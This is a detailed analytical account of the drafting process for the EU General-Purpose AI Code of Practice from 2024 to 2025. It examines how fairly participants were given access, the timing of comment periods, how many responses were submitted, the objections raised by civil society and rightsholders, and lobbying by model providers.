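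The summary meetings did not fully substitute for access to the provider workshops. According to the European Commission, the Chairs summarised the working groups' discussions for the Plenary in November 2024. Participants already had access to those discussions, whereas for the provider workshops they were supposed to receive the minutes.

The Commission did not reply to the investigators' questions before they published, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded to Euronews. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as saying that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The quoted remarks do not mention the minutes, and they are hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which described the provider workshops as an addition to the meetings that everyone could attend. Regnier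 may have meant that the Plenary, the working groups and the surveys had the same rules for all, which is true but leaves out the workshops.

The evidence that the AI Office broke its promise is mainly anonymous testimony, but the testimony is credible. Nearly 1,000 people were supposed to receive the minutes, so a false claim that nobody had would have been easy to expose, and the Commission could have done so by giving the date it sent them. The minutes seem to have existed, since a later request for access to Commission documents covered five sets of workshop minutes, but the complaint is that the people who needed them during the drafting did not get them.

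### One drafting round for two organisations

The table compares the access of two example participants in the round after the second draft appeared on 19 December 2024. One is a rights organisation with two staff members and the other is a large model provider, both admitted to the Plenary. The table assumes that the AI Office kept the first round's rule of one survey response per organisation.

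| Channel | Rights organisation | Model provider | Direct contact with the Chairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five working group meetings, 13–17 January | One representative per group | One representative per group | Only for selected speakers and top-ranked questions |
| Written survey, due 15 January | One response | One response | None |
| Provider workshops, week of 20 January | Not invited | Invited | Yes |
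| Summary Plenary, 27 January | Can attend | Can attend | Chairs present a summary |
| Comments on the template for training summaries, due 31 January | Can comment | Can comment | None, because the AI Office handles it |
| Meeting with an individual Chair | Possible | Possible | Yes, if the Chair agrees |
| Meeting with the Commission | Possible | Possible | None |
| Lobbying national governments, whose representatives met the Chairs in late January | Possible | Possible | Second-hand |

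Seven of these eight channels were formally open to both groups, which gives Regnier's statement some support. Only the eighth, the provider workshops, came with an invitation to talk to the Chairs. The European Commission had called the workshops "crucial" because they let providers "discuss directly" with the people writing the Code.

Staffing widens the gap in the channels that both organisations share. Following all five working group meetings would take one of the rights organisation's two employees most of the week in which the survey was due. The provider could send a copyright lawyer to one meeting and a security engineer to another while a third person filled in the survey. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. That sounds like a guess,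 but the companies surely had larger policy teams.

Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, held individual meetings with both AI companies and other stakeholders. According to the record he published, Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, in January and February 2025 he discussed the second draft with at least six companies that develop generative AI: OpenAI, Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Midjourney. He also discussed it with the picture agency Getty Images, the German news agency dpa, a society of copyright scholars and the Open Future Foundation, a non-profit that works on the digital commons. In March, he met a confederation of music publishers and Hugging Face on the same day.

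Some people other than providers also talked to a Chair in private. The copyright scholars met Peukert about the first draft in early December, more than a month before the earliest company meeting on his list, which was with OpenAI on 16 January. Some rightsholders and at least one non-profit also had private conversations, and may have learned more from them than from any working group.

Still, these meetings did not make up for unequal access to the workshops. The companies on the list could meet Peukert alone and also meet all the Chairs as a group, while Open Future could count only on a meeting with Peukert. That meeting took place on 26 February, about six weeks after OpenAI's and less than two weeks before the third draft, when a large change would have been harder to make. The list does not show who asked for a meeting and did not get one. It covers only one Chair and one subject,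 so it also does not show how easily a group working on discrimination could reach the Chairs responsible for systemic risk.

Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works on AI governance at the non-profit The Future Society, took a harsher view of private contacts in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They argued that providers had "a special seat at the table" from the start, and that bilateral meetings gave a few leading American companies a further privilege. Peukert's record supports the first claim better than the second, because American companies got many of the private meetings, but so did people who disagreed with them.

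### Google's complaint that developers were outweighed

Industry argued that the process gave model providers too little weight. On 16 October 2024, a week before the first provider workshop, the lawyer Yann Padova told the industry roundtable that reconciling the views of almost 1,000 stakeholders would be a major challenge and that the expertise of model developers "must take priority". In its account of the event, CCIA said that providers made up only 5% of admitted participants. It argued that this already risked contradicting the AI Act, because Article 56 distinguishes between "participate" and "support".

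The legal argument is weak, because the Act sets no quotas and a provider can participate fully in a meeting where it is outnumbered. The practical worry deserves more attention, because if the Chairs had judged each measure by how many participants supported it, a few dozen companies would have lost most of the arguments, including some where they were right about what was technically possible.

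Google raised the same concern in a complaint to the Commission in January 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory dismissed the complaint, but both can be right, because Google counted participants while its critics compared how much access each participant had.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how providers could get more time each even if the Chairs spent most of their hours in meetings dominated by other stakeholders. Suppose that in one drafting round the Chairs held five two-hour working group meetings, with 300 participants in each, and then spent four hours in workshops with 30 providers. A provider could reasonably say that the Chairs mostly heard from other people, since they spent ten hours in the working groups and only four with providers alone. But if the time were divided equally among those present, someone who attended every working group meeting would have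 two minutes in total. A provider who also attended the workshops would have another eight, or five times as much time overall.

The average understates how different the two settings were for an ordinary participant, because meetings do not divide speaking time equally. In a working group, most people would have had no speaking time, while a few would have had several minutes each. In a workshop with 30 companies, a provider that wanted to speak probably could have done so.

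Direct contact with stakeholders matters most when drafters are unsure whether a claim is true, whereas headcount mainly helps them judge how widely people share a view. If 200 participants want a stricter rule and 30 providers say that no one could implement it, the drafters have to test that claim by talking to the providers and to someone with the knowledge to dispute what they say. The workshops let the drafters talk to the providers. Without minutes, they would hear an informed challenge only if a Chair happened to seek one out, or if an outside expert guessed what the providers had said and addressed it in writing.

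In the surveys, the European Commission asked participants to rate each measure in the first draft, on a scale from removing it entirely to leaving it almost as it was, and to explain their rating in a text box. Counting the ratings would have favoured the majority that worried Google. The explanations gave a small organisation a chance to change a Chair's mind with a good argument short enough to fit in the text box.

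## Written comments on the drafts, November 2024 to March 2025

Written comments were the only dependable way for most participants to reach the Chairs, because commenting required no speaking slot or votes from others. The AI Office held four rounds of comments. The first, a consultation in summer 2024, was open to anyone interested in the subject. The other three were surveys, one on each draft, which only Plenary participants and observers could answer.

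The consultation took place before any draft existed, so its early results were very general. For example, about 90% of respondents supported data governance as a way to reduce risk, according to CEPIC, which is easy to agree on when nobody has said what a company would have to do. At least half of the respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees, so being small did not keep people out at this stage, though the later surveys on the drafts took more work.

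### The survey forms

COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) is a blank copy of the first form. Its section on transparency and copyright covered 17 measures and sub-measures. For each one, participants could give a rating and use three text boxes to explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a key performance indicator (KPI), a way to check that a company had carried out the measure. Each of the 51 boxes held up to 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. Participants could skip whatever did not interest them.

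The boxes on the list of systemic risks and on risk assessment were much smaller, with a limit of 500 characters (about 80 words). In one of them, the AI Office asked how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A child-protection group could upload a longer document at the end of the survey, but it had no guarantee that a Chair would open it.

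Short answer boxes made sense for people who would have to read hundreds of answers, but they also favoured participants who knew exactly which words they wanted changed. A replacement sentence fits into 80 words, but explaining an unfamiliar harm often takes more.

In the transparency part, the AI Office put five questions to model providers only, including which documentation would cost them the most and which information they would prefer not to make public. It did not ask downstream providers which information they most needed, although it asked everyone which topics required more detail.

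The second survey was more even-handed in this respect. The AI Office now had a separate form for the first working group, and COMMUNIA (2025) published its completed copy. Every respondent could say which documentation items burdened providers unnecessarily and where the draft fell short of its transparency goals. The limit for each text box had risen to 3,000 characters. Neither survey covered the public summary of training content, so rightsholders had to comment separately on one of the subjects they cared about most.

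### How long participants had

The European AI Office said in its call that participants could comment on each draft "within two weeks in writing". The comment windows were as follows, with days counted from the day after publication.

| Draft | Published | Comments due | Calendar days | Working days | Working group meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Thursday 14 November | Thursday 28 November, noon | 14 | 10 | Days 4 to 7 |
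| Second | Thursday 19 December | Wednesday 15 January, noon | 27 | 16 | Days 25 to 29 |
| Third | Tuesday 11 March | Sunday 30 March | 19 | 13 | In the week starting on day 6 |

The 16 working days exclude 25 and 26 December and 1 January. Someone who also took leave from 23 December to 3 January had nine working days for the second draft, one fewer than in November. COMMUNIA's response is time-stamped 19:55 on 15 January, almost eight hours after the deadline, so the AI Office may have been flexible about the exact hour.

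If the two weeks started when a draft came out, the AI Office kept its promise each time and exceeded it twice. This is probably the better reading, since the call describes written comments as responses to successive drafts. But the sentence about two weeks also mentions the working group meetings, so a participant could have understood it to mean two weeks after the meeting. By that measure, all three comment periods were shorter than promised. In November, participants had seven to ten days left after their group met. In January, the technical risk mitigation group had two days, and the governance and copyright groups met only after the deadline, according to the European Commission's schedule.

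Time to comment is more useful after a meeting than before it, because participants who have heard the Chairs explain a measure can drop comments based on a misunderstanding or answer an argument that someone else has just made. In the second round, participants had a long time to read the text but almost no time to comment after hearing the Chairs explain it.

Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they received little notice before having to review documents. Deadlines for speaking slots sometimes passed before the text arrived. In a private complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, the European Writers' Council called the procedure "rushed" and "highly inappropriate".

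Another complaint, from Corporate Europe Observatory, was that the third draft was nearly a month late, that the AI Office did not communicate about the delay, and that the draft then arrived in participants' mailboxes without notice. This is somewhat overstated. The AI Office had announced the draft for the week of 17 February and published it on 11 March, about three weeks late. The Commission's website did announce the delay and gave the end of February or early March as the new date, as Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025) reported.

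However, that announcement came on Friday 21 February, at the end of the week in which participants were expecting the draft. The AI Office may not have emailed them about it, in which case anyone who did not check the website would have missed it. The new date was also vague. A policy officer who had kept the second half of February free for the Code would have had to find time again in March, with a few days' notice or none.

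### Companies complained about time too

The technology industry disliked the timetable as much as civil society did. When the second draft appeared, CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) protested that stakeholders had been given "only 10 days" to comment on the first, which is correct if counted in working days. The trade association asked the Commission to give stakeholders and independent experts enough time, and warned that companies might not sign the code without major improvements.

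CCIA had already objected to the holiday deadline in *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog that called commenting during the end-of-year holidays "unreasonable".

The companies and their critics agreed that the comment periods were too short, and all had the same deadlines. The short deadlines still hurt providers less, because they could use their workshops to raise points missing from their written comments.

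The AI Office eventually accepted the complaint. When it postponed the final Code in spring 2025, it cited a need for "extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to a news item from STM, an association of academic publishers (*Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

The AI Office may not have been able to do much better within the original timetable. Of the 136 days between the first draft and the last deadline for comments, participants had 60 to write comments and the Chairs had 76 to read them and redraft. Longer comment periods would have left the Chairs less time for that work. Producing two drafts instead of three would have eased the pressure on both sides, but participants would have had one fewer chance to comment.

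### How many responded

In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chairs reported 427 submissions to the summer consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, so roughly a third of them responded to each of the first two drafts.

The other two thirds may have been satisfied, too busy, or mainly interested in following events. Every respondent had to choose a category on the form, but the Chairs did not break the totals down by type of participant, so the totals do not show whether large companies and trade associations responded much more often than rights groups or individual academics. If they did, the written comments would have had a different balance from the Plenary as a whole.

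A later source gives different numbers. In a 2026 request for documents, published on the website AsktheEU, a researcher listed approximate totals for the forms that the Commission holds:

- First draft: 354 forms.
- Second draft: 229 general forms and 150 forms for Working Group 2, which dealt with risk assessment.
- Third draft: 158 general forms and 107 forms for Working Group 2.

The first total matches the Chairs' figure. The second is 379 (229 plus 150), which is 43 more than the Chairs' 336. The difference could have arisen without an error if the Chairs counted respondents and the Commission counted forms. From the second draft on, the AI Office used several forms, and a participant in two working groups could fill in one for each.

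The list may also be incomplete. COMMUNIA responded to the second draft on a form for Working Group 1, which does not appear in the list under that name. The researcher was interested in safety and security and may have left out forms on other subjects. For these reasons, adding up the forms does not give a reliable number of respondents for either draft.

Comparing the same form across two rounds is safer. Between the second and third drafts, the number of general forms fell 31%, from 229 to 158, and the number of Working Group 2 forms fell 29%. Unless the AI Office changed what each form covered, written participation fell by nearly a third in the last round. Fatigue is a likely reason, and some participants may have thought that the important choices had already been made.

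### What the Chairs could do with the comments

The Chairs had 21 days between the deadline for comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. They received 354 responses, about 17 a day, weekends included, for thirteen unpaid experts. CCIA Europe thought they had only two weeks, which is too short if it means the whole period. But the Chairs also had to write the new draft, and if they stopped reading a week before publication, they would have had to read about 25 responses a day.

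In the same weeks, the Chairs also had the provider workshops, and they outlined their work to the AI Board on 10 December and to a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December.

It was still possible to read every response. If the average response had 2,000 words (an invented figure), all 354 would total about 700,000 words, which one person could read in 47 hours at 250 words a minute. The Chairs could divide the reading by subject, and the AI Office's contractors reportedly reviewed or summarised comments for them. I would guess that the Chairs spent less time reading than deciding what to do when two well-argued comments contradicted each other.

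Under one sentence in the second draft, companies would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure that they had lawful access to the copyrighted works they used. COMMUNIA considered this stricter than EU copyright law and wanted the Chairs to delete it. A coalition of 16 rightsholder organisations, whose letter to Virkkunen appears on Magazine Media's website, considered it weaker than the law and wanted a firm duty. The Chairs could not satisfy both. According to COMMUNIA, the EU courts had yet to interpret the legal concept in question.

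The Chairs acknowledged that they were short of time. They wrote in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that there had been "insufficient time" to develop detailed proposals. In the opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they said they had focused on clarifications, essential details and proportionality because of the "short timeframe" since receiving comments. They warned that the final Code might not keep a suggestion they had adopted, and said of anything that had not changed that "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet".

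In the same statement, the Chairs said that they had reviewed the comments thoroughly and made "substantial changes" because of them. They may have read every response and acted only on those that were quick to resolve. A participant whose suggestion was missing from the second draft could not tell whether the Chairs had rejected or postponed it. The sensible reaction was to send it again, which meant more work for both the participant and the Chairs.

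The next round was easier for the Chairs, who had 55 days between the January deadline and the third draft, or about six responses a day. If they had published in the week of 17 February as planned, they would have had to handle about ten a day. The delay annoyed participants but gave the Chairs more time to consider their responses.

### What participants learned about their comments

In its call, the AI Office did not promise to publish submissions or to give reasons when the Chairs rejected one. For the summer consultation, it promised a summary of the aggregated data in autumn 2024 but kept the survey responses confidential.

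Confidentiality probably encouraged some companies to write more freely about their products and costs, but it also prevented outsiders from comparing the comments with the next draft. If the Chairs attributed a change to stakeholder feedback, participants could not tell whether 200 respondents had asked for it or three.

The summary meetings did little to fill this gap, partly because those of 22 November and 28 March took place before written comments were due. The Chairs therefore could not have summarised all the comments at those two meetings. Only the meeting of 27 January came after a deadline.

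Each draft had an opening statement that described the changes in broad terms. With the third draft, the Chairs also provided an executive summary, two sets of frequently asked questions, an explainer and an interactive website. These made the text easier to understand, but readers could understand a new measure without learning why the Chairs had turned down an alternative.

A short response document would have let participants stop repeating arguments that had failed and correct any that the Chairs had misunderstood. The first draft had 22 measures, so three sentences on each, giving the main requests and the reason for the Chairs' choice, would have filled two or three pages. The AI Office planned something similar for its template for training summaries. According to the European Commission, it would report on the feedback it had received during the March working group meetings.

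### Who thought their comments counted

Partnership on AI commented on transparency and on safety and security, and found most of its recommendations in the final Code. It still wanted more guidance on what companies should disclose to the public. It did not publish a list matching each recommendation to a passage in the Code, and the Chairs may have already intended to do some of what it recommended.

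COMMUNIA's experience is easier to check because it published its views on successive drafts. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) objected to the treatment of open datasets and to a reference to a Commission list of alleged piracy sites. Its response to the second draft welcomed changes on both points. This shows that a small non-profit could get what it asked for within one round, although others may have asked for the same changes, so COMMUNIA's comments did not necessarily cause them. It was less happy with the next draft, and complained in the title of *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that copyright transparency was "unwanted".

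Some model providers also felt that the Chairs had listened. Their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, marked confidential, thanked the Chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft and recognised "some clarifications" in the second. Polite openings are normal in lobbying papers, so this is weak evidence that the providers were satisfied.

The rightsholders' coalition wrote that the second draft "fails to fairly reflect" the creative sector's comments, even though the co-chairs had acknowledged them. Its main example was robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated crawlers should avoid. Rightsholders had explained that this file does not work for everyone who wants to refuse AI training, and COMMUNIA, which often disagrees with them, had made much the same point. The coalition said that the co-chairs had acknowledged "overwhelming feedback"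 on this and then ignored it.

This complaint is more serious than one about losing an argument. If the coalition's account is right, the Chairs knew about a widely shared objection and kept their approach without giving a reason the coalition accepted. They may have had a good reason, or they may not have got to the issue in three weeks. Their warning about unchanged passages is consistent with either explanation.

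The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit, took part in three of the four working groups. It told the AI Office that the requirements in the third draft "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act", and asked for firm commitments where the draft only encouraged companies to act. In its public summary, CAIDP did not identify earlier comments that the Chairs had rejected.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, praised the Chairs' "openness and constructive approach" in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), but found that the draft still had significant shortcomings for consumers. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some in civil society applauded how inclusive the process was, but said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers to taking part.

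In the last round, participants got mixed messages about how much they could still change. On 11 March, the Chairs asked for comprehensive comments on every part of the Code, including unchanged passages. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants at the civil society workshop later that month heard that only minor changes would be possible. BEUC, which attended a civil society workshop on 24 March, limited its final comments to transparency and the list of systemic risks because it saw little scope for substantial changes.

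## Objections and the closing round, March to July 2025

Within about three weeks of the third draft's release on 11 March 2025, authors, news publishers, rights organisations and members of the European Parliament protested publicly, and the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) left the process. Most of their objections were to the text. One way to identify the procedural ones is to ask whether the same people would still have complained if they had liked the draft.

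### The letters of March 2025

Three federations of literary translators, journalists and writers had the most to say about procedure. In CEATL, EFJ and EWC's *Not fit for purpose* (2025), a letter of 21 March to Commissioner Virkkunen and the AI Board, they objected mainly to the copyright measures, which they considered weaker than EU law. They also called the consultation "increasingly hectic and still non-transparent" and criticised the division of work, in which the Chairs were writing the rules on opt-outs while the AI Office was writing the template for the public summary of training content. Authors wanted that summary to list individual works, because without a list they could hardly check whether a company had respected an opt-out. They therefore had to argue for the opt-out rules in one consultation and for the list in another.

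The federations added that the Chairs had ignored their main concerns in every round. This is harder to class as a procedural complaint, since drafters can consider a comment properly and still reject it. But the Chairs seldom explained why they rejected a comment, so the federations could not tell whether it had been considered or ignored.

The European Writers' Council (EWC), one of the three federations, also made the private complaint about a "rushed" procedure. That objection is purely procedural, but Corporate Europe Observatory quoted only a few words of it, and those words are not in the letter of 21 March. The complaint may be connected to an earlier letter from February, mentioned in the European Federation of Journalists' news item *Not fit for purpose* (2025).

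In News Media Europe's *Statement of concern regarding draft AI code of practice* (2025), news publishers questioned the "quality, independence and fairness" of the consultation. They suspected a political agenda behind the draft, driven by the belief that weaker intellectual property rules would make Europe more competitive. This accusation was more serious than a complaint about deadlines because the Chairs' authority depended on their independence.

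On 28 March, Fortune (2025) reported that a coalition of rightsholders, including international federations of film producers, record companies and journalists, would rather have no code than the third draft. The coalition objected to the draft's content. The duties in the AI Act would have applied even without a code, so this position was less drastic than it sounds.

In a letter that became public on 25 March, the MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act told Virkkunen that the draft made it "suddenly entirely voluntary" for providers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, quotes them as calling it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code after legislators had agreed on the law's text. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they asked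 Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

Their procedural objection concerned who may decide what the law means. In the passages these outlets quote, the MEPs did not mention the provider workshops, although Brando Benifei, a signatory, had protested in 2024 against a process that would start with providers alone. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven MEPs among the signatories, while Corporate Europe Observatory mentions eight current and former MEPs. The eighth was probably Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for Spain's Council presidency as a member of its government.

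Soon afterwards, sixteen organisations and individuals sent Virkkunen a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz and the EWC. Almost all of the letter is about the draft's content, particularly its treatment of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as optional risks. The Chairs had explained this choice in material published with the draft, so the signatories could answer their arguments one by one, an opportunity few other critics of the drafts had.

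In their only remark about procedure, the signatories wrote that the process had "made many gains", but that they feared the Chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Some of them were more critical elsewhere. Within the same few weeks, the EWC had told Virkkunen that the drafting was "not collaborative with rightsholders at all". A joint letter has to suit everyone who signs it, so the fact that this one did not mention the provider workshops does not mean that the signatories were content with them.

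### One workshop for civil society

Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one on 24 March, in the same week as the fourth round of provider workshops. The European Commission said the Chairs had planned it to allow "even more targeted interactions". The AI Office timetable that the Commission displayed on 29 March listed that week's provider workshops but not the civil society workshop.

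Comments were due on Sunday 30 March, which gave participants four full working days after the workshop to add what they had learned there. BEUC was nevertheless grateful for the workshop. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said participants heard that only minor changes were still possible. She thought the workshop showed that the organisers saw civil society input as "secondary at best".

When the Commission announced the third draft, it mentioned no such limit and said the Chairs would finalise the Code based on feedback. Van der Geest is the only named source for what the Chairs or officials said at the workshop, but BEUC also expected little room for substantial changes, which makes her account more believable.

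If someone did predict only minor changes after the third draft, the prediction was wrong. The third draft had 18 commitments and the final Code has 12. Merging could explain some of that reduction, but in July the drafters also announced that they had deleted provisions on public transparency, which several participants considered a major change. The Chairs may have sincerely expected only minor changes, since in March they still planned to finish in May and had only about a month for redrafting.

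### Leaving or staying

RSF withdrew from the negotiations on 2 April. Berthier (2025), the head of its technology desk, wrote on Bluesky that RSF would not play "useful idiots" in the self-regulation of AI and that the process was "doomed to fail". RSF objected that the draft had no guarantees for the right to reliable information. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that RSF was also worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation.

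RSF objected to the procedure because of the technology industry's "overwhelming influence". Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, added, "We have not been heard." In the posts and the remarks the press quoted, RSF did not say how the industry had exercised this influence or mention the provider workshops. The withdrawal is good evidence of RSF's frustration, but it adds little to what other participants had said about access.

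RSF left three days after the last comment period closed, so it gave up little more than a seat at the closing Plenary. If it had left in November, it would have missed two more rounds of comments. Its departure drew some attention to its criticism.

Organisations that stayed had doubts. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that if civil society groups kept taking part, "they get to rubber stamp it", but that the "bare minimums" might fall without them. Others also feared that a walkout would only weaken the Code.

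The authors' federations tried to stay in the process without supporting the Code. The Chairs had introduced the third draft as the result of a "collaborative effort", to which the federations replied "We object." They wrote that the AI Office should not use authors' involvement to legitimise the Code unless the text improved very substantially. The Commission still credited the input of over 1,000 stakeholders in the press release that accompanied the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and listed rightsholders and civil society organisations among them. This is roughly what the anonymous representative had feared, although it is hard to see how the Commission could have described the process without mentioning who took part.

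RSF's departure changed the drafting little. Providers had a much stronger threat, which was to refuse to sign the Code. Another civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources" if providers did not sign it. Meta's announcement in February that it would not sign called the purpose of the whole process into question.

The departures worried some politicians. The French Senate's European affairs committee noted "widespread discontent" in its *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), dated 14 May, and asked the Commission to bring everyone back together. It accused AI providers of "blackmailing" the Commission over signing. It also complained that the AI Office had shown stakeholders only fragments of the template for training summaries, not a complete draft. The committee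 wrote of "some players leaving the negotiations", but the press coverage and the campaigners' report name only one, RSF.

### The investigation of 30 April

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April, two days before the legal deadline for the Code. It is the source of much of what outsiders know about the meetings. It draws on interviews with insiders, confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to national governments, a BusinessEurope paper sent to a Swedish ministry, and public information about the AI Office's consultants.

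The people it quotes by name include Van der Geest, two representatives of the EWC, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. It has no interview quotes from Chairs, AI Office officials or provider employees, and it was published without a reply from the Commission. Of the three consulting firms, Wavestone declined to say what tasks it had done, and the other two did not respond.

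The lobby papers are the strongest evidence in the investigation. The companies wrote them to persuade governments and had no reason to misstate their own demands. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers on at least one point, which suggests coordination. The descriptions of meeting formats are also fairly reliable, because hundreds of other participants could have contradicted them.

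The investigation is weaker on what happened inside the provider workshops, since it includes no account from anyone who attended one. It also cannot show why the Chairs changed a particular measure. The lobby papers went to national governments, so if a later draft matches them, the Chairs might have heard the argument from a government, from the companies at a workshop, or in a survey response. They might also simply have agreed with it. People unhappy with the process were probably more willing than others to talk to two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying.

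Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the investigators, offered a further explanation, telling Kroet that the Commission's "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness had opened the door to aggressive lobbying. In the same week, the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US government's mission to the EU criticising the Code. Political pressure of this kind might have weakened the draft even if the Chairs had never met providers separately. In its later denial, as Kroet quotes it, the Commission did not discuss the lobby papers.

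### Ebers's case against the open process

The legal scholar Martin Ebers also thought the procedure was flawed, but he objected to the large, open process itself. He made this argument in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, published on Verfassungsblog on 8 April 2025.

Ebers argued that because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as "part of EU law", the way they are made has to respect the rule of law. He expected the Court to treat an approved Code in the same way, because the Code would influence how the Commission enforces the AI Act. EU Regulation 1025/2012 sets rules for making standards, but the drafting of the Code relied only on Article 56 of the AI Act, which "vaguely authorizes" the AI Office to invite stakeholders.

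Ebers wrote that the AI Office first planned to draft the Code behind closed doors, then went to the other extreme and involved nearly 1,000 participants. That number and a very short timetable, he argued, left little room for careful deliberation. He added that many of the academics in charge had no legal training or experience with technical standards. He also wrote that standardisation experts had no meaningful part in the process, the European Parliament had no input and member states had no oversight.

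Civil society organisations thought the third draft asked too little of providers, while Ebers thought it added duties that the Act does not contain, such as having external evaluators assess a model's systemic risks before its release. The MEPs had argued two weeks earlier, as Ebers did, that a code must not rewrite the law, but they thought this one made the law narrower, not wider.

Some of his factual claims are too strong. The Chairs had presented their work to both the AI Board and Parliament, and two of them were law professors. The European Commission (2025) later told the French Senate that all member states had been closely involved and that it had passed the Senate's opinion on to the Chairs before they finished. However, none of this obliged the Chairs to follow what governments or MEPs told them, so it fell short of oversight.

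The legal comparison with standards is also open to question, because following the Code brings no presumption of conformity. Ebers expected the Code to be approved through an implementing act, which would have strengthened his argument, but the EU has since removed that step.

Another reply is that the alternatives were not obviously better. Ebers himself wrote that work on standards for general-purpose AI was at an early stage. Without a code, the Commission could have written common rules itself, probably with fewer people involved. The standards system would not have solved civil society's access problem either, since Ebers describes it as a structured dialogue between regulators and industry. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, writing on Verfassungsblog in July, treated Article 56 as a co-regulatory procedure that the legislators had chosen, and called the finished Code a "promising step forward".

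Ebers's point about missing rules holds despite these replies, and civil society could have used it too. Without rules on minutes or on who could see drafts and when, participants who thought the AI Office had treated them unfairly could appeal only to its promises and to general principles of good administration.

### The 102 days after comments closed

The last written comment period ended on 30 March, and the Code came out 102 days later. *GPAI launch 2 August 2025*, a slide deck from the law firm Taylor Wessing (Frank, 2025), gives the dates of the final meetings.

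| Date in 2025 | Days after comments closed | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 April | 23 | The AI Office consults on separate guidelines, including who counts as a model provider |
| 2 May | 33 | Legal deadline for the Code |
| 30 June | 92 | AI Board meeting |
| 2 July | 94 | Provider workshop |
| 3 July | 95 | Closing Plenary |
| 10 July | 102 | Publication |

The AI Office scheduled no further round of comments. It had expected to present the final version from May onwards but missed the deadline. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* reported that the text would not appear until early summer. The AI Office told participants by email to expect it "ahead of August 2025". The Chairs had planned to redraft for about a month but took more than three, during which most participants had no scheduled contact with them.

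Lobbying continued. At the start of April, twelve associations from Europe's digital sector called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In May, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked the Commission to keep the Code "as simple as possible". An EU official told Euronews that month that US companies were "very proactive", but that they seemed to be pulling back because of the change of administration in Washington.

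Civil society organisations and rightsholders also wrote to the Commission, but they were commenting on a March draft that the Chairs were rewriting, and they did not know which of their objections were still relevant.

### Who saw the final text

On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote, without giving a source, that a few leading US companies had "exclusive access to the latest version of the text" as well as bilateral meetings, which some rightsholders and academics also had.

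The claim about the text is hard to check. In July, a group of MEPs made a similar claim in a letter, which Andrews quotes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They asked how due process was protected if the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant changes while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". "Most providers" is a larger group than a few US companies, and it probably included some European ones, because fewer than half of the companies reportedly invited to the provider workshops were American.

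The two statements may not be independent. The MEPs wrote "reportedly", so they had the information second-hand, possibly from Nemitz and Oueslati's sources or from their article.

The timing gives the claim some support. In late June, Kroet reported in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* on an internal document about a workshop planned for the following week, which would cover the final Code and the "benefits of signing the Code". This was almost certainly the provider workshop that Frank dates to 2 July, one day before the closing Plenary. Companies could hardly discuss signing the Code without knowing what was in it.

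Other participants seem to have received less. In an open letter dated 4 July (European Writers' Council, *Code of Practice*, 2025), the signatories thanked the Commission and the Chairs for presenting the "key changes" at the Plenary. Relying on what the presenters had told them, they argued against one of those changes without quoting the new text, and asked to go back to the second or third draft. Oueslati's organisation, The Future Society, signed the letter.

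Providers probably saw the final text, or at least more of it, before everyone else. The evidence that only a handful of US companies saw it early is weak.

The AI Office had a good reason to show providers the text, since their lawyers could not recommend signing from a slide presentation alone. But that does not explain why it could not have sent the same file to the Plenary. It had already published three complete drafts, so confidentiality was not much of an obstacle.

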